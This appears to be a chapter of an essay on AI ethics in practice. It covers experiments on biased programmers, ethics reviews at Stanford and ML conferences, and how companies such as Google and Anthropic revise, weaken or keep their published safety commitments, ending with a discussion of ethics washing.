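*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that avoids the problem of measuring intentions. About 400 machine-learning engineers wrote programs that predicted people's mathematical ability from details in a job application. Most were on a university training course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group got data that represented the population well, and the other three got data with realistic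 gaps in whom it covered. Of these three, one received no further help, one received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one received the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for the gaps.

Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The paper helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

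A company that wants fair software would therefore do better to pay for representative data than to circulate a statement about fairness. The experiment covered only one kind of bias in one task, and it tested reminders and technical advice, not a professional code. Still, it gives little reason to think that awareness of bias is enough.

### Where concerns get lost at work

Experiments like these isolate individuals, whereas developers usually work in organisations with budgets and managers. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or oversee AI systems for fighting human trafficking. The interviewees included developers, researchers, police and people from charities and companies. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found most of them through professional contacts or referrals, and each interview lasted 30 to 90 minutes.

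Everyone in the field opposes trafficking, so the field has something close to the common aim that Mittelstadt says AI lacks. The interviewees still disagreed about what responsible work required. One interviewee's organisation ran a chatbot for people who might be exploited. Its designers assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so they required no account, did not collect IP addresses and added a button for leaving quickly. Another interviewee, who searched the dark web for evidence, thought strict data protection made victims harder to find.

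Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which an ethical concern can disappear:

- **Nobody notices it.** An investigator who combined visa, travel and financial records had almost nothing to say when asked whether the indicators could lead to racial profiling.
- **Something else outweighs it.** A man or woman selling software that rates the risks in supply chains explained that "we still need to drive revenue first."
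- **The person who holds it cannot act, or passes it on.** A researcher wanted to work alongside the people who would use a tool, but the fellowship paid for no such thing. A developer thought that ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied the technology.
- **It does not survive in the product.** Some tools never reached users, and others stopped when the staff who looked after them left.

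Ethics training might help with the first of these but would do little for a researcher with no budget. The successes also depended on circumstances. One team refused to let its tool collect photographs of workers, although frontline staff wanted them, because the risk to the workers was too great. A team member credited their careful fieldwork to the "luxury of time" at a research institute.

The interviewers relied on people's accounts of their own work and did not speak to trafficking survivors. A sample of fourteen people is too small to show how often concerns disappear at each point, but it is enough to show that people who share an aim can still disagree about how to pursue it. Giving AI developers a common purpose would therefore not by itself solve Mittelstadt's problem.

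Binding rules can also lose their force inside a company. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how a small German-led research team took the AI Act to the developers at one start-up. Simon Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, extracted 14 requirements from the Act. In November 2025, eight employees (seven engineers or developers and one product manager) spent a 90-minute workshop working out how to meet them. An outside researcher helped to run the workshop, and the authors followed the results for eight weeks.

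The employees welcomed some requirements that helped them with their own work. The Act requires certain systems to keep automatic logs, for example, and the engineers already wanted logs to find out why customers were getting errors. The employees found that they already met other requirements, such as telling users when they are dealing with AI. But they saw little value in formal risk management and detailed technical documentation, which they thought mainly served auditors.

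That last reaction is a problem for anyone who expects law to make up for the limits of principles. An auditor needs the documentation because the company might be wrong about its own product. If developers regard it as paperwork, they may produce documents that satisfy the letter of the Act but are of little use to the auditor. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest explaining how each requirement improves the product. This may work for logs, but some documents do exist for outsiders' benefit, and developers would be right to see them that way.

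The workshop did change some attitudes. One participant no longer saw governance so much as a "necessary evil". Yet seven of the eight agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources. The company was also unusually willing. Its products were not high-risk under the Act, so it was preparing voluntarily, and it already held a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covered the organisation's policies and had not automatically made developers aware of what the Act would require of each product. The study is weak evidence about companies in general because it had only eight participants, who knew that a colleague was studying them.

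### Reviews that can withhold something

Medical review boards have power because researchers need their approval, but most AI research does not require it. Under the Common Rule, a board reviews risks to the people taking part in a study, and it should not consider the "possible long-range effects" of applying the results. A university team could build a program that helps governments track dissidents without ever needing a board's approval, provided the team did not experiment on anyone.

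Funders could fill this gap by asking applicants about possible harms. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), large public funders do ask about the impact of research, but in terms such as "public benefit" that give applicants little incentive to mention harms. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme went further by checking the ethics of every proposal it considered funding.

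Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to review the social harms of research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who designed and ran it, describe its first year in *ESR*. Anyone applying for a grant from the university's institute for human-centred AI had to submit a statement on the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Applicants also had to state a principle for reducing each risk and explain how they would apply it in their design. The organisers added this requirement after early applicants named risks but played them down.

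The institute first chose on merit which proposals it wanted to fund. A panel drawn from departments as varied as computer science, philosophy, anthropology and medicine then reviewed them. At least two members read each proposal and rated their concern from 1 to 5. Applicants whose proposals caused concern had to respond, sometimes over several rounds, before the institute released the money.

One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether a program rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present, testing it with diverse groups of students and consulting experts on educational equity. Another team, working on sensors that detect stress at work, promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published.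 This was a weaker result because an employer who buys the sensors can ignore the papers.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year and asked for responses on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported all 41. This could be evidence that the panel improved projects without blocking them, but it also means nobody has seen whether the panel would refuse one. The panel could only recommend a refusal, because the institute kept the final decision.

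Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. All 23 were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt that it had influenced their project's design. The second figure is imprecise because so few people replied, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. A few applicants had chosen this grant because of the review, so they were probably more receptive than most researchers. The survey recorded opinions soon after the process and did not check whether researchers kept their promises, although the organisers planned to ask about them in annual grant reports.

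The review continued after its trial. In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew on five years of running it to urge the National Science Foundation, a major American funder, to promote similar reflection.

AI conferences have a different kind of leverage because researchers build careers on papers at a few prestigious meetings. One of these, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), can refuse a paper or accept it on conditions. Its reviewers can flag a submission for ethical concerns, such as how the authors collected their data or how others might misuse the work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021, when NeurIPS introduced new ethics guidelines, it accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. Researchers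 had submitted about 9,000 papers that year, so rejection on ethical grounds was extremely rare, though the threat of it may have led some authors to fix problems in advance.

Nishi and colleagues wanted to know whether authors change their research after it is flagged. They could not easily study this at NeurIPS, which publishes rejected papers only with the authors' consent, so they used a similar conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all submissions and reviews. They found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected, and the team traced 446 to a later public version. They then compared the two versions of each paper by hand.

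| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The real changes, made by 76 teams, included removing identifying details from data, adding safety tests and seeking approval from a review board. The other teams left the criticised methods and procedures as they were. Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories in full and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

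These figures may understate the effect of a flag because they leave out authors who abandoned their projects, or overstate it because some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for other reasons. A flag also does not prove a fault. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers raised the concern, and some authors may have been right to disagree. Interviews could have helped settle this, but only three of the 25 authors the team invited took part.

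Even with these doubts, the contrast with Stanford suggests that the timing of review matters. The Stanford panel questions researchers before they have spent the money, when changing a dataset is still easy. Conference reviewers see finished work, and authors they reject can submit it elsewhere to people who don't know it was flagged. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence, and having conferences review the ethics of a project before the full paper exists.

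Neither kind of review applies to a company that pays for its own research and does not need to publish it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that businesses could attach a review to something else that teams want, such as permission to hire staff or interns. Managers could then withhold approval from a team that had not dealt with the risks. But they could also abolish the review when it became inconvenient, whereas a university that abolished its medical review board would lose its federal research money.

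## What a company's published promise binds it to

A company that reviews its own research can abolish the review without telling anyone. If it has published a promise, outsiders can at least notice when the company breaks it. How much they can demand depends on whether the company really made a promise, how it worded the promise and who can change it.

OpenAI led other people to expect a particular act when it signed the Paris Declaration's promise of shutdown mechanisms, and they may make plans that depend on it. Its welcome of the Dumfries House Principles only expressed an opinion about what matters.

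The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that breaking a promise is wrong because the promiser has deliberately led someone to count on an act, knowing that they wanted to be sure of it. On this view, only the person who received the promise can release the promiser. Someone who has promised a friend a lift to the airport cannot cancel the duty by ringing the night before, although that is better than not turning up. A pledge on a company's website has no single recipient, so nobody can release the company from it. People may still rely on the pledge. For example, a researcher may take a job because of it, and a legislator may decide that a law can wait.

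### Soft verbs and escape conditions

The verb determines how much a company has promised. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, sorts the verbs in developers' safety frameworks into four ranks. "Will", "must" and "commit to" rank highest, together with plain statements of what the company does. "Intend to" and "aim to" rank second, "may" and "consider" third, and "recommend" last. A company that says it "aims to" test every model has to make an honest attempt, while one that says it "may" test its models doesn't have to test any.

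A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind wrote that its safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It later wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Sometimes a company can honestly promise only to try. In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised only to seek to detect such content on their platforms and address it appropriately. No platform can guarantee that it will catch every fake video, so a firm promise to catch them all would have been false. But the companies could have made a firm promise about something within their control, such as answering every report from an election official within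 a day.

An escape condition excuses a company from a firm promise in certain circumstances. The commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Read literally, this let a company release a model that matched GPT-4 without having to meet the commitments. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

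Other conditions depend on what competitors do. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. The argument for such a clause is that a safeguard protects few people if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if every developer adopts such a clause, the first to release a dangerous system without adequate safeguards allows all the others to weaken theirs. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

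### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Even a firm, unconditional promise is weak if the company can delete it. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that a person bound only to himself is not bound at all, because he can release himself whenever he likes. A company that writes its own rules is close to this position, although the public may be watching.

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, and in June it published its AI principles. These listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, added that Google would keep working with governments and armed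 forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

The weapons pledge was fairly definite. Readers could agree that it ruled out a missile guidance system, though they might have disagreed about software that helps an analyst pick targets. The surveillance pledge was less definite because governments dispute what the accepted norms are.

Google published new principles on 4 February 2025 and left out the list. In a blog post explaining the new version, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They also noted that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and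 other measures to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Human Rights Watch objected that Google had abandoned red lines it had set for itself, and took this as evidence that voluntary principles cannot replace law. Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2021, told Bloomberg that Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people directly.

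Google's reasons support some change to the weapons pledge, since someone who thinks democracies need strong armies can reasonably want a capable company to help them. They do much less to justify dropping the line on surveillance, because a democracy can lead in AI without violating international norms on spying. Google could answer that unlawful surveillance is still contrary to its principles, but a promise not to build something is simpler than a promise to exercise oversight and due diligence.

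Whether Google broke its promise depends on what it led people to expect. It had never said the list was permanent, and it had warned that its approach might change as it learned. A careful reader could expect Google to keep to the list only until it decided otherwise. But the employees who had protested in 2018 had reason to expect a firmer commitment, and they had no say when Google released itself from the promise.

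### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, meaning the training of larger and more capable ones, or to delay their deployment. This commitment applied only if the models became dangerous faster than the company could put the required safety procedures in place.

Anthropic rewrote this promise in October 2024. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the update as maintaining the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But if the company could not put certain required safeguards in place at once, it now promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's explanation. The company retained a narrower promise to pause training if a model's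 capabilities outran the company's security.

Anthropic removed that promise too in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

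- If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

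Neither applies to a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards, which is when a company is under the most pressure to hurry.

In the new version, Anthropic also added promises to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and to seek outside review of some of the reports. It also promised to maintain a public list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap, though it describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

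Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

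Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave further reasons in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its next generation of models against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so much that the effect would be similar. By his account, staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement did not come into force soon. He also thinks that a rigid commitment can direct effort to the wrong place. He worries, for example, that the earlier policy made Anthropic concentrate on preventing the theft of its models and neglect many small, dull improvements to its general security.

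Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic had bound itself to keep its policy whatever happened later. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get a different impression and that Anthropic is responsible for that. This admission matters on Scanlon's account, because a company owes people something for the expectations it deliberately encourages, whatever its small print says.

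Using an escape clause is also different from removing the promise. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped to develop the idea of such policies, suggested a clause that would let a developer keep scaling if the risk from its rivals was unacceptable. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful rivals move ahead, "has not yet arisen". It could therefore have kept the promise and publicly admitted breaking it if it ever had to.

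Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer cannot show whether the risk from its models is low or high. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one of its models posed little risk of helping people make biological weapons. Nine months later, even after a randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in this position could not honestly announce that its work had become unsafe, and people might dismiss a dramatic pause as a false alarm.

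Chris Painter, a director at METR, liked the emphasis on public reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Without a fixed line, a company can take a series of steps that each look reasonable and end up doing something it would once have refused to do. A vague limit makes this worse, because there is always a respectable argument for one more step. It helps to set the limit in advance, before there is a finished product to sell.

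*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. But it raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The two sides disagree mainly about what makes a published promise work. Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models considerably harder to misuse for making weapons, because many teams with other priorities had to cooperate to meet a public standard. He attributes this to the embarrassment of falling short, which does not require an unbreakable commitment. If he is right, goals that a company may revise could work nearly as well. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) offers a little evidence for this. The company aimed to find weaknesses in its biological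 and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme, and reported success in October 2026, almost three months early. But this was a single goal, and Anthropic both set it and judged the result.

In April 2026 Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations its commitments did not cover, and the July version keeps that sentence. "Consider" is near the bottom of Zhu's ranking. On 30 November Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this was to let safety and security measures keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

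The pause is evidence against reading the February rewrite as proof that Anthropic would never hold a model back. It also shows why people want promises, since outsiders could not have counted on it beforehand and cannot insist that it continue. The pause applies to general release, whereas the 2023 promise also covered training. Two days later, the July text was still the current version on the policy's web page, where Anthropic (2026) lists every revision.

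### Counting the changes that companies do not announce

Google and Anthropic both announced their new rules, and journalists reported what the companies had removed. Most revisions attract less attention. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, wanted to know how much of a revision readers would miss if they relied on the company's explanation of it.

Zhu tried to collect every public version of the frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 Seoul summit, along with every changelog, marked-up copy and announcement, but could not recover three known versions. The collection has 43 framework files, including some that a company had replaced with different wording under the same version name. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing each commitment from the older text to the newer one and then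 looking for new commitments, which produced 710 entries.

A change is material in this study if it alters at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who must act or be involved, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result of a test. Rewording at the same strength does not count. Deleting an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because the company had promised to cover everything on the list, but deleting an item after "for example" is not, because the rule is the same without it.

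The next step is to check whether the company's explanation would tell a reader that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| Category | What a reader learns from the company's explanation | Real example | Number in an invented revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | The subject and the direction of the change | Meta's changelog stated that its rule for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | 7 |
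| Partly announced | The subject only | Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve, and wrote that it was "adjusting" the timing | 7 |
| Silent | Nothing about this commitment | OpenAI weakened a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, and its twelve-item changelog did not mention it | 6 |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company did not identify. There are two versions of it, depending on how one treats a partial announcement:

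Strict rate = (partly announced + silent) / all material changes

Lenient rate = silent / all material changes

The invented revision in the last column has 20 material changes. Its strict rate is (7 + 6) / 20, or 65%, and its lenient rate is 6 / 20, or 30%. The 35 percentage point difference is the share of changes the company mentioned too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed.

The real figures are almost the same. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an explanation. They contained 392 material changes, of which Zhu classed 252 (64%) as silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them, so no rate could be calculated. The headline figures therefore leave out the company that told its readers least. They also leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy with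 every alteration marked, because a marked change can't be silent.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Zhu's count makes the revisions look worse than they were. It includes as weakenings the changes that weakened a commitment in one way and strengthened it in another, although leaving these out only lowers the figure to 70%. It also excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in a single revision by Meta. If each of these counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to just under half of all material changes.

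Companies also explained weakenings less clearly. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies were about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but they more often left the direction of a weakening unclear. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one dangerous capability partly by a doubling of the recent rate of AI progress. It removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu does not infer an intention to mislead, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

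These numbers depend on many judgements. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped to code all 710 entries and made most of the initial judgements. Zhu then decided 244 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45, which led to one change. Further runs of the model disagreed with the coding of 249 entries, and Zhu reviewed those again. No other person coded the material independently, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study.

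The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries and often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was full or partial. The conclusion that readers cannot identify most material changes from the companies' explanations is therefore safer than the exact share that went unmentioned.

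Longer explanations did not clearly lead to fuller disclosure. Zhu counted more than 14,000 words in what Anthropic published to explain version 3.0, but classed 58 of the version's 86 material changes as silent on the strict reading. Anthropic announced the most important change, the end of its unilateral promise to pause, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The company publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but not for this rewrite, the largest. Developers already have some legal duties to explain revisions, but none to list every change. Zhu proposes adding that requirement.

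### Whether companies do what they promised

A company can also fail to keep a promise it has not changed. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. Fifteen companies had joined by September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The eight commitments covered subjects such as testing models before release, sharing information about risks and marking AI-generated images.

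The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They drew four indicators from the seventh commitment, including whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. To score this point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the others.

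OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The average was 52%, according to the journal's summary of the study by Wang and colleagues. The article gives slightly higher averages in two places, but its listed company scores average about 52%.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

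A zero on this rubric means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and so have few weights to protect. But secrecy cannot explain why companies scored only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because such schemes work better when more people know about them.

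Some high scores are equally hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those without audio or image models passed automatically. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because nobody had defined what "protecting children" required.

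The scores also do not measure what the commitments achieved. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged less than 45%. The first group may have tried harder, or the White House may have started with companies that already did most of these things. Measuring the effect of the commitments would require knowing what each company would have done without them.

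One promise in the Seoul commitments of 2024 was much easier to check. The companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next international AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Twelve developers have done so, but six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published theirs when Stelling and colleagues wrote. The deadlines in the September 2026 pact between the White House and AI developers are just as easy to check.

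Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, then graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria included whether the company stated how much risk it would accept and whether someone independent of management checked its decisions. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving less credit for wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's score is for the version before the February 2026 rewrite.

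The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the developers could promise much more than they do. The Emirati company G42 came third, but its result needs some caution because SaferAI had helped write its framework.

These grades measure what companies promise, not what they do. A developer with a vague document would score badly even if its private precautions were excellent, and an impressive document would score well even if the company ignored it. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of poor follow-through. Its framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its draft framework had also set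 specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the version of the framework that xAI published the following month no longer contained them.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, had similar difficulties assessing the accord on elections. By the end of 2024 the accord had 27 signatories, and the centre compared their public statements with the accord's eight commitments. Companies described some real work, such as labelling AI-generated content, but reported it unevenly. The accord did not require regular reports or an independent check, so the centre could not establish how well most of the measures had worked. A year with few damaging fakes would not have settled the question either, because propagandists may have had little use for them.

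Outsiders can use public documents to prove that a company missed a deadline or deleted a sentence, but not to find out whether it followed its security rules on a given day or whether a safety team it has described has ever stopped a release. The documents are least useful for checking conditional promises. A developer promising to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold usually runs the decisive tests itself and decides what the results mean. If it then releases the model, an outsider who reads only what the company publishes cannot tell whether the model was below the threshold, the tests were too weak to detect the danger, or somebody in the company chose not to count the result.

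## Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using talk of ethics to look responsible or hold off regulation without changing conduct. When outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise, some suspect that it never meant to. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) credits the term "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, a British professor of internet law, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018.

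Wagner's example is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethical the company was. She blamed the British government for the Royal Free's unlawful sharing of patient records with DeepMind. The regulator had faulted the hospital trust and not DeepMind, so she had some basis for denying that the company was responsible. Wagner objects that she answered a question about the law by talking about the company's ethics.

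Some people use the term more loosely. Papademas and colleagues describe ethics washing as proclaiming principles without changing behaviour, which would include an organisation that tried to change and failed. But an honest failure is a different fault. Amsterdam's welfare program, for example, stayed biased, but the city had paid for the tests that revealed the bias, and it scrapped the program. Vague wording doesn't prove bad faith, because people who disagree often settle on it honestly. Withdrawing a pledge doesn't prove bad faith either, because the company may have meant the pledge when it made it.

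To show ethics washing, a critic needs evidence that the company wanted credit for its framework or a delay in regulation, and that it would have behaved the same way without the framework. Outsiders can rarely observe either, so much of the evidence comes from insiders.

### Does talk of ethics delay laws?

Critics worry less about undeserved praise than about laws that legislators put off. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

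1. Companies gain from looking ethical.
2. A voluntary text costs them little.
3. The text gives lawmakers a reason to wait.
4. Voluntary texts therefore delay regulation.

There is good evidence that companies gain from looking ethical. According to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both told investors that products seen as unethical could harm the companies' reputations and finances.

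Many voluntary ethics frameworks cost companies little, but not all. Green cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley companies, which found that staff responsible for ethics looked for practices "which the organization is not yet doing but is capable of doing". Such practices are cheap almost by definition. But a pledge not to make a specific product can be expensive, because the company may have to turn down contracts.

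The evidence that lawmakers wait is much weaker. Some people in the industry hope they will. The same ethnography found that speakers at Silicon Valley ethics events routinely presented ethics as the self-regulation needed to stave off government rules. Metzinger, the philosopher who lost the argument over red lines in Brussels, told university leaders at a conference in Paris that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" for this purpose, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). Klöver and Fanta report his reasoning that the longer a debate lasts, the longer a company can operate before a law disrupts its business.

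Wagner also blames governments, because he thinks officials who cannot or will not regulate find ethics an "easy" option. In 2018 the European Commission announced ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asked why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented. He argues that rights that appear only in guidelines are "potential" rights, because nobody can claim them in court. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them, so people might have to suffer many well-publicised violations before it acted.

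These sources give reasons why companies and officials might want a delay, but they don't show whether one occurred. The European case partly contradicts the argument, since the Commission used the expert group's guidelines when it planned its rules for high-risk AI. Without the guidelines, the law might have come sooner or been harder to write, and no one has found a good way to tell.

In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, who spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, distinguishes between no legal rules, moderate rules that require technical adjustments, and strict rules that limit or ban a technology. Technology companies tend to support the first two options and oppose bans. Large companies may even prefer moderate rules to none, because they can afford compliance teams that smaller rivals cannot. On this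 account, talk of "fair" and "responsible" AI can help the industry by steering lawmakers towards a mild law as well as by preventing one.

Ochigame's main example is the Partnership on AI, a group that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 and that the Media Lab joined. In 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement on a Californian bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of software to help decide who stays in jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such software altogether and objected that the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. The final version listed minimum requirements for using the software responsibly and added that many experts thought it unjust to detain anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Joichi Ito, who ran the Media Lab, complained privately that the Partnership's members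 "water down stuff we try to say".

The emails that Ochigame quotes are good evidence that critics inside the Partnership had little power. They are weaker evidence that profit decided the matter because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the large member companies sold software for these decisions. Facial recognition is a better example of profit shaping a company's position. While several American cities were banning its use, Microsoft, which sold the technology, lobbied for a Washington State law that would require bias tests instead of a ban. Microsoft may still have sincerely believed that testing was the better policy.

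Green reports that Ochigame's article divided people who study technology. Some thought it ignored the many scholars and activists who use ethics to expose harm. Others replied that those scholars and activists do not call their work "AI ethics" and do not want the label.

### Who pays for research on AI ethics

In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre. Metzinger said nobody believed the gift was sincere. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, replied that it had no obligation to Facebook and that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", as Times Higher Education reported. This is a reasonable standard, but applying it means finding out whether industry money changes what researchers study and conclude.

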